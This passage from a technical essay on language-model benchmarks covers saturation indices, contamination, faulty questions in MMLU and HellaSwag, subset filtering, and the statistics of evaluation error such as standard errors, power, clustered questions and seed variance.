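All five move to a different band, and only LiveBench, a general test with regularly updated questions, stays at the edge of high saturation. The conference version of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports a similar result from its own sensitivity check, in which only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) keep their band when the true number of questions replaces its square root. The order of the benchmarks changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions of the index. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks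 compare in saturation than of how many are saturated. Using the true number of questions can only lower S, so the count of 29 could only stay the same or fall.

The bands also fit poorly with another rule in the paper, under which the top models count as statistically similar if the gap between them is below 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an S above 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam has an S of 0.22, so its top five models count as similar even though its saturation is labeled "low". The gap between those models is 11.4 points on 2,500 questions, or 8.7 standard errors when calculated with the true number of questions.

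Still, there is a reason to use a larger standard error than the textbook formula gives, because the formula covers only the variation from the choice of test questions. Leaderboard scores also differ because of prompts, answer formats and scoring software. Mai and Liang found gaps of up to five points between developers' published MMLU scores and their own reruns. A standard error of 3.5 points for MMLU is therefore not absurd for leaderboard comparisons, but it is much too large when one team runs both models under the same protocol.

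But the square root is a crude correction for such errors. It multiplies the standard error by 4.7 for a test of 500 questions and by 10.9 for MMLU, although there is no obvious reason why differences in prompting should affect a longer test more. A better correction would use measurements of how much scores vary between protocols, but few leaderboards supply them.

Errors in the data could also change the verdict. The team's records list 564 questions for GPQA Diamond, which has 198. With the listed scores of 87.7% for the first model and 82.9% for the fifth, S is 0.80 with the wrong number and 0.88 with the right one, so the verdict would be the same. A larger problem for old tests is that leaderboards often omit new models. The leading developers no longer report HellaSwag scores, so its top five may well be models that nobody now considers the best.

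### What goes with saturation

Akhtar and colleagues also asked which kinds of benchmark saturate. They fitted a regression that predicted S from nine kinds of property at once. Age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects.

Older benchmarks were only modestly more saturated, and the trend was not statistically significant. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the mean index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. Developers have had longer to improve their models on older tests, but models in general have also improved over that time, and the two effects cannot be separated in these data. Benchmarks with more citations also had higher indices, but the link was no longer significant once the team controlled for age.

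The effect of size comes partly from the formula. If two models again score 93% and 91%, S is 0.94 with 500 questions, 0.72 with 14,042 and 0.42 with 100,000. Larger tests would therefore have lower indices even if the scores on them were bunched just as tightly. More questions do make it easier to detect a small difference, but the regression is not independent evidence of this, because the number of questions is on both sides of the equation. This also helps to explain why the regression accounts for as much as 88% of the variation in S.

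Removing questions from a benchmark does not change the real gap between two models, but it increases the error in measuring that gap. A subset would therefore appear more saturated than the full benchmark, unless its questions separated the models unusually well.

Several other properties had little effect. The 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options were no more saturated than the 31 that ask for free text. The 44 English-only tests were more saturated than the 16 multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Tests written by experts, however, were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age. The team names ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles about abstract rules, as an expert-made test that had not become saturated.

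### Contamination and private test sets

MMLU and HellaSwag are on the public web, where developers collect training text. A model trained on the questions can recall answers instead of working them out, a problem known as contamination. Akhtar and colleagues cite an experiment by Deng and colleagues (2024), who removed one of the wrong options from MMLU questions and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 produced the exact missing text 57% of the time. Subject knowledge alone would rarely be enough to do that, since there are many ways to write a wrong answer.

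HellaSwag scores can also rise sharply with a little relevant training. Google's 2023 report on Gemini lists a score of 87.8% for Gemini Ultra. After about a hundred more training steps on web pages that matched HellaSwag's training questions, the model scored 96.0%, above the human level. The two tests used different numbers of worked examples, but this is unlikely to explain the eight-point gain. A difference of a few points between two models on HellaSwag may therefore reflect their training text more than their common sense.

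Akhtar's team found no meaningful difference in how quickly public tests and private ones, whose questions are kept secret, become saturated. They had expected the private tests to saturate more slowly. In their conference slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) conclude that keeping a test set private does not protect it once developers know what the questions are like.

The study includes too few private benchmarks to support such a firm conclusion. One version of the paper counts 8 and another counts 4. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, chance alone could move the saturated share in a group of eight by 35 percentage points in either direction. Private benchmarks could therefore saturate considerably more or less often than public ones without the study detecting it.

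A private test can also saturate because models have learned to do the task. Secrecy keeps scores meaningful by making the answers harder to memorise, but it is unlikely to stop scores from reaching the ceiling as models improve. The same is true of fresh questions. LiveBench replaces its questions regularly to avoid contamination, yet it has the highest index of the five in the table above.

### Mastery, saturation and stagnation

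Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the maximum. They use the word stagnation when the top models have similar scores but are still well short of the maximum. LiveBench is a case of stagnation. Its top score was only about 79%, so its high index doesn't mean that models had mastered it.

The index measures only the first condition. It has no independent estimate of the ceiling, so the team uses the best score so far, which the best model reaches by definition. The total of 29 therefore includes stagnant benchmarks as well as saturated ones. The difference matters because a stagnant test can become useful again. If a new training method raises one model's LiveBench score from 79% to 90%, the benchmark will separate that model from the others. On MATH-500, the best model already scores 99.2%, so the top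 score can rise by less than a point. Akhtar and Reuel cite the first version of ARC-AGI as a test where progress stalled and then resumed.

Faulty tests can also produce a plateau. Akhtar's team points to SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench's tasks. OpenAI found that some tasks models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions, so a model could improve at programming without improving its score.

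*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the index to different kinds of task. The mathematics tests with high saturation all had top scores close to 100%. Six of seven creative-writing tests were also highly saturated, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Some question-answering tests also had top scores well below the maximum, including Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries.

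Majumdar attributes the pattern to a limit on some tasks that no model can exceed. A request for a story leaves out what the reader likes, whereas a mathematics problem contains everything needed to find the answer. The pattern fits this theory, but there are simpler explanations. The formula assumes that each answer is right or wrong, while writing tests usually rely on a judge's grades, and Akhtar's team warns that such scores need a different estimate of error. Small tests also get a high S almost automatically, and a plateau at 80% may only show that the test cannot detect improvement.

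The best models answer nearly all the usable questions in MMLU and HellaSwag, so in that narrow sense the two benchmarks are closer to mastery than to stagnation. The top MMLU score is above the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts. Evidence of contamination makes high scores weaker proof that the models have mastered the underlying subjects.

### What a full run is worth on a saturated test

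When a benchmark is saturated, an evaluator learns less from running it, but the run costs just as much. If every leading model scored between 91% and 93% on MMLU, a guess of 92% for the next one would usually be right to within about a point. A full run on GPT-6.2 Sol with reasoning costs about $157 and would mostly confirm that guess. It could still reveal a fault, such as a bad prompt format or ability lost during later training, but a few hundred questions would be enough to notice a large drop.

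On a saturated benchmark, guessing the same score for every model would give a very small estimation error but would be useless for ranking. Low error is therefore easy to achieve, and a subset that estimates scores to within a point may add nothing to what the evaluator already knew.

Most of the money also goes on questions that cannot affect the ranking. If one model scores 93% and another 91%, they must both be right on at least 84% of the questions, since 93 + 91 − 100 = 84. On MMLU that is about 11,800 questions, which account for at least $132 of the $157 if every question costs the same. For GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on HellaSwag, the share of such questions is at least 90.7%. A random subset has the same problem. On average, at most 16 of 100 randomly chosen MMLU questions could separate the models scoring 93% and 91%.

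The index uses only the five best models on a leaderboard, so a benchmark with an S of 0.9 may still rank small models and early checkpoints well. SmolLM2's letter-format score on MMLU, for example, was still rising late in training and far from any ceiling, so its developers learned something from each test. Developers test small models and early checkpoints most often, and the reason to shorten those tests is cost rather than saturation. For the leading models, a subset that left out only the questions they all answer correctly could save money without losing any information about their order, but it is difficult to identify those questions before running the next model.

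## What inspection of the questions shows

Some of the questions that leading models still miss on MMLU are faulty. They leave out necessary information, offer no right option or have a wrong official answer. Any subset drawn from the benchmark can contain the same faults, and a subset that exactly reproduces the full benchmark's scores will also reproduce the errors these questions cause in them.

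### Faulty questions in MMLU

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 questions, 100 drawn at random from each of the 57 subjects. Fourteen experts, all co-authors, looked for each question's original source, compared the source's answer with MMLU's, and then judged for themselves whether the question was sound. The resulting labelled set is called MMLU-Redux.

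The experts found faults in 338 questions. After weighting each subject by its size, they estimated that 6.49% of MMLU is faulty, or about 910 questions, with a chance error of roughly half a percentage point. The table gives the share of each kind of fault, with a real example.

| Fault | Share of MMLU | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | An argument that Timothy is spoiled and therefore inedible, without the source's instruction to name the fallacy |
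| Unclear options | 0.44% | An astronomy question in which 10¹⁶ appears as 1016 |
| No right option | 0.62% | A psychology question in which a copying error turned 0.12 into 0.42 |
| Several right options | 1.54% | A logic question that accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same |
| Wrong official answer | 1.42% | A virology question whose official answer is to prevent Ebola outbreaks by sending the American army to West Africa |

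The faults cluster in a few subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and 33 of those had a wrong official answer. Logical fallacies had 26 faulty questions and college chemistry 25, while nine subjects had none. Professional law had 18, but it is by far the largest subject, so it accounts for about 30% of the estimated total of faulty questions. Many of its questions have more than one defensible answer because they omit the jurisdiction.

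Deciding what counts as a fault takes some judgement. Three annotators independently labelled five of the worst subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question was faulty at all ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic.

### The effect on the best scores

A model that knew every subject perfectly but had not memorised MMLU's official answers would still lose about 2.7 points. It would lose 1.42 points on questions with wrong official answers. It would also lose three quarters of 0.62 points by guessing on questions with no right option, and 0.77 points on questions with two right options, where it would pick the official answer about half the time. If it also had to guess on every unclear question, it would lose another 2.2 points, so the highest score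 it could expect is about 95% to 97%. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.9%, so faulty questions may explain a large part of the 7.1 points it missed.

Guessing also adds noise. If two equally good models guess independently on these questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 0.12 points on the full benchmark and 1.4 points on a random subset of 100 questions. This noise is negligible on the full benchmark, but on the subset it is larger than many gaps between leading models.

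Memorisation could do more damage on the full benchmark because its effect does not average out. A model that had memorised half of the wrong official answers would gain 0.7 points over an equally able model that had not, which is more than the 0.4 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Gema and colleagues saw a possible sign of memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. However, most of the faulty questions in those two subjects have several right options, so a model can choose the official one without having seen it before.

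### Faulty questions in HellaSwag

In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet label all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation split. Claude marked 39.7% of the situations as containing ungrammatical text, including 95.7% of those from video captions. It marked 21.1% of the questions as having another ending as good as the official one, 4.1% as having no plausible ending, and 84.5% as having at least one nonsensical wrong ending.

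These figures are less reliable than those for MMLU because they depend on one model's judgement. Some of the labels also look too strict. If a fifth of the questions had two equally good endings, a careful reader would get about half of those wrong and score around 89%, but people scored 95.6%. The open model Qwen 2.5 32B picked the official ending in 83% of the questions that Claude labelled as having no good ending, so those endings cannot all be equally bad. Chizhov and colleagues also cite an earlier check of 300 questions by Edwin Chen, who estimated that 36% contained errors.

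The nonsense endings are a more serious problem. The official endings come from text that people wrote, and a model can often reject the others because they are badly written, without considering what would happen next. To test this, Chizhov and colleagues showed ten open models the endings without the situation. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Many of the unchanged choices were wrong, which suggests that memorised answers are not the main cause. The next table gives the models' percentage accuracy under log-likelihood scoring, which is calculated from the study's counts of matching and differing choices.

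| Model | With the situation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 87 | 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84 | 62 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 70 | 52 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62 | 47 |
| Granite 3.1 1B | 62 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59 | 44 |
| Pythia 1B | 46 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 42 | 32 |
| PleIAs 1B | 41 | 34 |

Including the situation raises scores, by 22 points for the two largest models. Without it, every model still scores well above the 25% expected from guessing.

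### Agreement and validity

The models fall in almost the same order in both columns. Apart from Llama and Granite, which are tied, only one of the 44 pairs changes order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.95. The scores are widely spread, which makes the models easy to order. Even so, a test with the common-sense part removed reproduces the ranking of a common-sense benchmark nearly perfectly, and an evaluator who looked only at rank correlation would accept it as a substitute for that benchmark.

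Agreement with the full benchmark is a different goal from validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Researchers who choose subsets from models' answer patterns usually aim for agreement, so they try to predict the full score, including points that a model lost to wrong official answers or gained from clues in badly written questions. A random subset of 100 MMLU questions contains six or seven faulty ones on average. Replacing them with sound questions would improve the test, but the subset would probably estimate the full score less accurately.

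Virology is an extreme case. Gema and colleagues list ten leading models that scored between 55% and 60% on the full set of virology questions and between 86% and 93% on the 43 sound ones. If the sound questions were used to estimate scores on the full set, the estimates would be off by more than 30 points on average, even though the sound questions are the better test of virology.

Chizhov and colleagues put validity ahead of agreement with the original benchmark when they built GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag. They removed questions with bad grammar, more than one good ending, or endings of very different lengths. They also removed questions that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without seeing the situation. This left 1,525 questions, or 15.2% of the original. Small models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag and large models scored higher, so GoldenSwag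 would be a poor way to estimate a HellaSwag score.

Without the situation described in each question, the ten small models scored below chance on GoldenSwag. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those models had helped to choose the questions. The cleaning also changed the subject matter. Claude objected to the grammar of nearly every video caption, so at most about 140 of the 3,243 caption questions can remain, and GoldenSwag is mostly how-to text.

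### Removing questions by rule

Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, tried to make tests smaller and more informative without human checking. They first deleted exact duplicates and MMLU's 895 questions on moral scenarios, which have an unusual format. They then ran seven strong open models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B, and applied three rules.

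The first rule removes questions as easy if all seven models give the right answer a probability above 0.8, but keeps a random tenth of them. The second removes questions as contaminated if all seven models do so when shown only the options. This rule does not separate memorised questions from those whose options give the answer away. For the third rule, software converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups questions whose numbers are very close, and deletes half of each group at random.

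| Test | Questions | Left after filtering | Removed | Kendall's tau with original ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 68.9% | 0.95 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 43.0% | 0.98 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 34.3% | 0.97 |

The tau values come from 29 models. Agreement is high largely because most of the removed questions were easy ones that the best models all answer correctly, so removing them cannot change those models' order. Qwen2 72B led Llama 3.1 70B by about 250 correct answers on the full MMLU and about 230 on the filtered version. The few models that swapped places on MMLU were at most half a point apart on the full benchmark.

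Filtering MMLU did not create any new room for improvement, although Gupta and colleagues also argue that the lower scores on the filtered version show the benchmark is not yet saturated. Qwen2 72B dropped from 84.1% to 74.3%, but deleting questions that a model answers correctly is bound to lower its percentage. Qwen2 gave about 2,230 wrong answers before the filtering and 2,060 after it.

The filter also raises the share of faulty questions. Good models rarely agree with an official answer that is wrong, so questions with wrong answers seldom count as easy. Virology lost only 23% of its questions, while high-school government and politics, where Gema's team found no faults, lost 73%. Combining the two studies subject by subject gives a rough estimate of the share of faulty questions in the filtered MMLU. The share is 7.6% if the filter was as likely to remove faulty questions as sound ones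 in the same subject, and about 11% if it kept all the faulty ones except those on moral scenarios.

Gupta and colleagues warned of this problem and tried to fix it by flagging questions that all seven models confidently got wrong. They flagged 1.4% of MMLU's questions, but nearly half of those had correct official answers, so the team dropped the step. When Gema's team gave Claude 3 Opus passages from Wikipedia to consult, it found more than 80% of the faulty questions but also flagged many sound ones. Current models would probably do better than these, which date from 2024.

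Comparing benchmark scores with an outside measure can test validity better than comparing them with the original ranking. Gupta and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Filtering raised the correlation between ARC scores and these ratings from 0.78 to 0.85, whereas deleting the same number of questions at random lowered it to 0.77. For MMLU, filtering raised the correlation only from 0.764 to 0.776, and for CommonsenseQA the correlation fell slightly.

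### Whether errors cancel out in a ranking

Faulty questions might have little effect on rankings if a wrong official answer lowers every good model's score equally. The virology results partly support this: all ten models scored higher on the sound questions, by 26 to 36 points, so most of the loss was common to all of them.

Gema and colleagues report large changes in rank, such as Llama 3.1 405B rising from 16th to first in virology. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the 16th place was among all the models on the HELM leaderboard and the first place was among only ten. Llama started eighth among those ten. On the 43 sound questions, the ten models got between 37 and 40 right and four tied for first, so chance could easily account for the new order.

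Other changes in score cannot come from removing faulty questions. College chemistry has 100 questions, and the experts judged 75 of them sound. GPT-4 Turbo scores 53% on the whole subject, or 53 right answers, but 76% on the sound questions alone, or 57 right answers. In human sexuality, GPT-4 falls from 91% to 43% when about a sixth of the checked questions are removed, which is also impossible if its answers stayed the same. The two sets of scores probably come from different runs or different ways of reading the models' answers, so they are poor evidence of how much the faults alone change a ranking.

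The defence is reasonable for models several points apart on MMLU, because only about 6.5% of the questions are faulty and the models lose many of the same points. It is weaker for models within a point of each other, since memorising a few dozen official answers could reverse their order. It also fails when a fault consistently rewards the wrong skill. If some models are better at recognising clumsy endings in HellaSwag, their advantage will appear in every large sample of its questions, so the ranking will be stable but won't measure common sense.

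## What sampling theory says about the number of questions needed

Chance error shrinks as the number of questions grows, but errors in the answer key distort a score however many questions a benchmark has. If a subset is drawn at random, sampling theory gives the typical size of the chance error before anyone runs a model.

### The error in a single score

Suppose a model can answer a share *p* of all the questions correctly, and an evaluator draws *n* of them at random. Each question counts as 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is *p*. A right answer lies 1 − p above the average and a wrong one lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is

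p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of what remains:

SE = √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

At 88% accuracy, p(1 − p) is 0.1056, so the standard error is 0.27 points on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and 3.2 points on a 100-question subset. The measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true score about 95% of the time, or within 0.5 points on the full set and 6.4 points on the subset. The average absolute error is about 0.8 standard errors, or 2.6 points on the subset.

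Halving the standard error of a benchmark score takes four times as many questions. A standard error of one percentage point requires 1,056 questions at 88% accuracy and 2,500 at 50%, the accuracy p at which the variance p(1 − p) is largest. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged developers to report the standard error beside every score, but few of them did.

Using the factor of 1.96 assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The method works worst when scores are close to 100%. If a model gets 97 of 100 questions right, the usual interval runs from 93.7% to 100.3%, which is higher than any possible score. The Wilson interval,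 one alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 91.5% to 99.0%.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, the ones that both get right or both get wrong have no effect on the gap between their scores. Let *d* be the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, and *g* the gap in accuracy. On each question, the difference between the models is 1, −1 or 0. Its square is 1 on a share d of the questions and 0 on the rest, so the average square is d. Subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance, d − g², and so

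SE of the gap = √[ (d − g²) / n ]

Suppose model A scores 88% and model B scores 86%, with both right on 82% of the questions, only A right on 6%, only B right on 4%, and neither right on 8%. Then d is 10%, g is 2 points and the variance is 0.0996. If each model had answered its own random sample, the variance would be 0.1056 + 0.1204, or 0.226. Using the same questions for both models cuts the variance by more than half without either model answering more questions.

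A d of 10% is realistic for models this accurate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. This makes d roughly equal to p(1 − p), which is 10.6% at 88% accuracy and 25% at 50%. Closely related models, such as two versions from the same training run, may disagree on fewer questions.

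### Ranking a pair and proving a difference

An evaluator who simply picks the model with the higher score will be right 80% of the time if the true gap is 0.84 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 0.84² × (d − g²) / g² = 0.84² × 0.0996 / 0.0004 ≈ 180

This counts a tie as half right. If ties count as failures, the number rises to about 225.

A significance test at the 5% level is stricter. It declares a difference only if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so that two equally good models produce a false alarm only 5% of the time. Power is the chance that the test detects a real difference. For 80% power, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

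n = 2.80² × 0.0996 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,950

The requirement is 11 times larger because the evaluator must now be able to rule out a tie. With 180 questions, the standard error of the gap is 2.35 points, so the measured gap must exceed 4.6 points to be significant. A true gap of 2 points would produce a measured gap that large only about 13% of the time. With 1,950 questions, the better model would score higher 99.7% of the time.

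| True gap (points) | Rank correctly, d = 10% | Detect, d = 10% | Rank correctly, d = 20% | Detect, d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,800 | 31,400 | 5,700 | 62,800 |
| 1 | 710 | 7,800 | 1,400 | 15,700 |
| 2 | 180 | 1,950 | 350 | 3,900 |
| 5 | 28 | 310 | 56 | 620 |

The looser standard may be enough for a developer who has to pick one of two training mixtures and loses little by picking the slightly worse one. It is too loose for a public claim that one model beats another, because it produces a winner even when the models are equal. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) takes the 80% figure from power analysis but applies it to ranking, so its results correspond to the smaller numbers in the table.

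In a similar example, Miller calculates that detecting a gap of three points takes 969 questions. The calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, but the stated assumptions (a variance of 1/12 for each model and a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, so the answer should be 727. Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, since many of the gaps researchers want to detect are smaller than three points.

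Comparing six models with one another involves 15 pairs, and testing each pair separately at the 5% level makes at least one false alarm much more likely than in a single test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's methods to any number of models at once.

### Which score the subset is meant to estimate

The formulas so far treat the supply of questions as unlimited, but MMLU has only *N* = 14,042. A larger subset leaves fewer of them untested, so the finite-population correction multiplies the variance by about 1 − *n*/*N*, where *n* is the number of questions in the subset. The correction makes almost no difference for 100 questions. It lowers the standard error by 29% for half the benchmark and to zero for the whole benchmark, since a full run gives the full score exactly.

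The correction reduces the 1,950 questions in the example to about 1,710. It matters more for small gaps. Detecting a half-point gap in full MMLU scores would take about 9,700 questions instead of 31,400. It also matters for short tests such as GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. The 180 needed for ranking would fall to just over 90.

It applies only if the evaluator wants to know the score on this particular benchmark. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call that benchmark accuracy and distinguish it from generalized accuracy, the share a model would get right in a wider population of similar questions. Even a full run only estimates generalized accuracy, with the standard error of 0.27 points calculated above. The variances add up:

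p(1 − p)/n = (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/n + p(1 − p)/N

The left side is the variance of a subset's score as an estimate of generalized accuracy. On the right, the first term is the error in reproducing the full score, and the second is the error in the full score itself.

Wang argues that most evaluators care about the underlying ability, and that the score on a fixed set of questions is the right target only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions. But for someone deciding whether to pay for a full run, the full score is the natural target. Generalized accuracy is also harder to define than the formula suggests, because the formula treats the benchmark as a random sample and nobody can say exactly which population MMLU's hand-collected questions represent.

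### Questions that come in groups

Results on questions about the same passage, or on variants of the same problem, are not independent. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. If each group has *m* questions and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be with the same number of independent questions. This factor is 1 when ρ is 0 and rises to *m* when ρ is 1, at which point each group provides only as much information as a single question.

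Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models on three tests. The last column converts the results into the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

| Test | Questions | Groups | SE, ignoring groups | SE, with groups | Worth (independent questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,900 |
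| MGSM (arithmetic in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but measures a model's score less precisely.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked how well such calculations predict real results. The main test used GSM-Symbolic, which turns arithmetic problems into templates and fills in different names and numbers. With one small model, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, 95% intervals calculated without accounting for shared templates contained the score on the full benchmark only 51% of the time.

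The grouping formula predicted that using ten templates would multiply the spread by 2.77, but the measured increase on held-out problems was a factor of 3.52. Finite-population corrections raised the prediction to 3.49, because drawing 100 templates used up much of the available pool and so gave an unusually precise estimate. Grouping mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, where the groups are software projects and ρ is only about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the spread from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

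Subjects can also act like groups if a subset leaves some of them out. Qiu drew subsets of a mathematics test by taking every problem from 12 of its 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Scores on these subsets varied almost three times as much as scores on subsets with a fixed mix. A short MMLU that samples all 57 subjects avoids this problem, but the version in HELM Lite has it because it keeps only five.

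### Asking the same question again

A model that writes its answers may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The variance of a result then has two parts, *V* from the choice of questions and *P* from the randomness of the answers. If the model answers each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of its score is (*V* + *P*/*K*)/*n*.

In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so V is 1/12 and P is 1/6. Answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, answering six times cuts it by five ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions takes as many answers as answering each question twice, but it cuts the variance by half. In general, with a total of B answers, n is B/K and the variance is (KV + P)/B, which is smallest when K is 1. Repeats are therefore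 worthwhile only when the evaluator has no more questions to add.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found the same on a 200-question sample of MMLU. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget first for new questions and then for new prompt wordings.

Repeating a short test can help a great deal, because one run is a poor guide to a model's average score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, including one with 30 questions and one with 40, and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, since independent answers to 30 questions cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points.

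Repeats help even more in comparisons, because two models tend to find the same questions hard. Comparing their scores question by question cancels out that shared difficulty and leaves mostly the randomness of their answers, which repeats reduce. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. The smallest significant gap between two models is about 11 points if the analysis ignores that both answered the same questions, 8 points if it compares them question by question, and 2 to 4 points if it also averages over many answers to each question.

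Log-likelihood scoring does not sample answers at random, so repeating a question adds no information. Miller suggests recording the probability the model gives the right answer instead of marking it 1 or 0, which cuts the variance by two thirds in the same example. However, average probability differs from accuracy, so a subset scored this way would not directly estimate the usual MMLU score.

### Differences between training runs

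A developer comparing two training recipes faces another source of chance, because the same recipe produces a slightly different model when training starts from a different random number, called the seed. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their seeds. They tested each model at 21 points during training and calculated the standard deviation of the ten scores at each point. The table shows the average of these standard deviations beside the standard error of a single score, calculated by dividing the paper's 95% intervals by 1.96.

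| Benchmark | Spread across seeds (points) | Standard error of one score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| MMLU, letters | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| HumanEval | 1.11 | 2.03 |

The spread is usually smaller than the standard error because all ten models answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would lower all their scores together. Letter-format MMLU is the exception. These models scored 25.9% on it, close to chance, and a model that always picks the same letter scores the percentage of questions with that letter as the answer. This may explain why their scores varied more than they would have if the models had guessed independently on each question.

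Scores vary much more between seeds on a subset of questions. The spread rose from 0.21 points on all 10,042 HellaSwag questions to 2.06 points on 100 chosen with a model of question difficulty. If seeds changed the answers to individual questions at random, the spread should grow by a factor of √(10,042/100), or about 10, which is close to the observed factor of 9.8.

The two collections of web text considered for SmolLM2, for example, produced models 2.2 points apart on HellaSwag. If the seed spread for those smaller models was similar, two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by 0.3 points on the full benchmark and 2.9 points on the subset. The full benchmark could then show which collection was better for HellaSwag, but a single run on the subset could not.

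Wang objects to using seed spread as the only measure of error, because it doesn't show how the models would do on other questions. Seed spread helps a developer tell a better recipe from a lucky run, while the standard error shows whether the result is likely to hold beyond the questions in the test. A developer needs both to claim that a recipe improves common sense in general.

### Errors and gains outside the formulas

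None of these calculations can show whether the questions are biased. MMLU's faulty questions would lower a perfectly knowledgeable model's score by 2.7 points, which is ten times the standard error of a full run.

The wording of the prompt causes a similar problem. Messing tried four prompts on the MMLU sample and got average accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%. Prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance, while the choice of questions made up 80%. But on all 14,042 questions, the variance from question choice would shrink by a factor of 70, to about 1% of the original total, and the prompt could become the larger source of error. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that produced many cut-off answers because it didn't ask for a letter. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%.

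In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made rougher changes, such as typos and extra spaces, that kept the meaning of each question. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU by about 2%, and a single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, though swaps between models with nearly equal scores could account for much of that figure. The changes explained up to half of the variance in a model's individual results, far more than in Messing's study. Many of the resulting differences would cancel out in an average over thousands of questions, but a larger test would not reduce any tendency of a prompt to favour one model over another.

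Answers from models tested earlier can make an estimate more accurate, but the formula for a random sample doesn't account for them. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) drew 50 questions at random and used earlier models' results to predict new models' full scores. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, this reduced the average error by 37%, as much as using 2.5 times as many questions would. Researchers can also use earlier models' answers to choose the questions, but then the formula doesn't give the error, because the questions aren't a random sample.

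## Experiments with random samples and clustered questions

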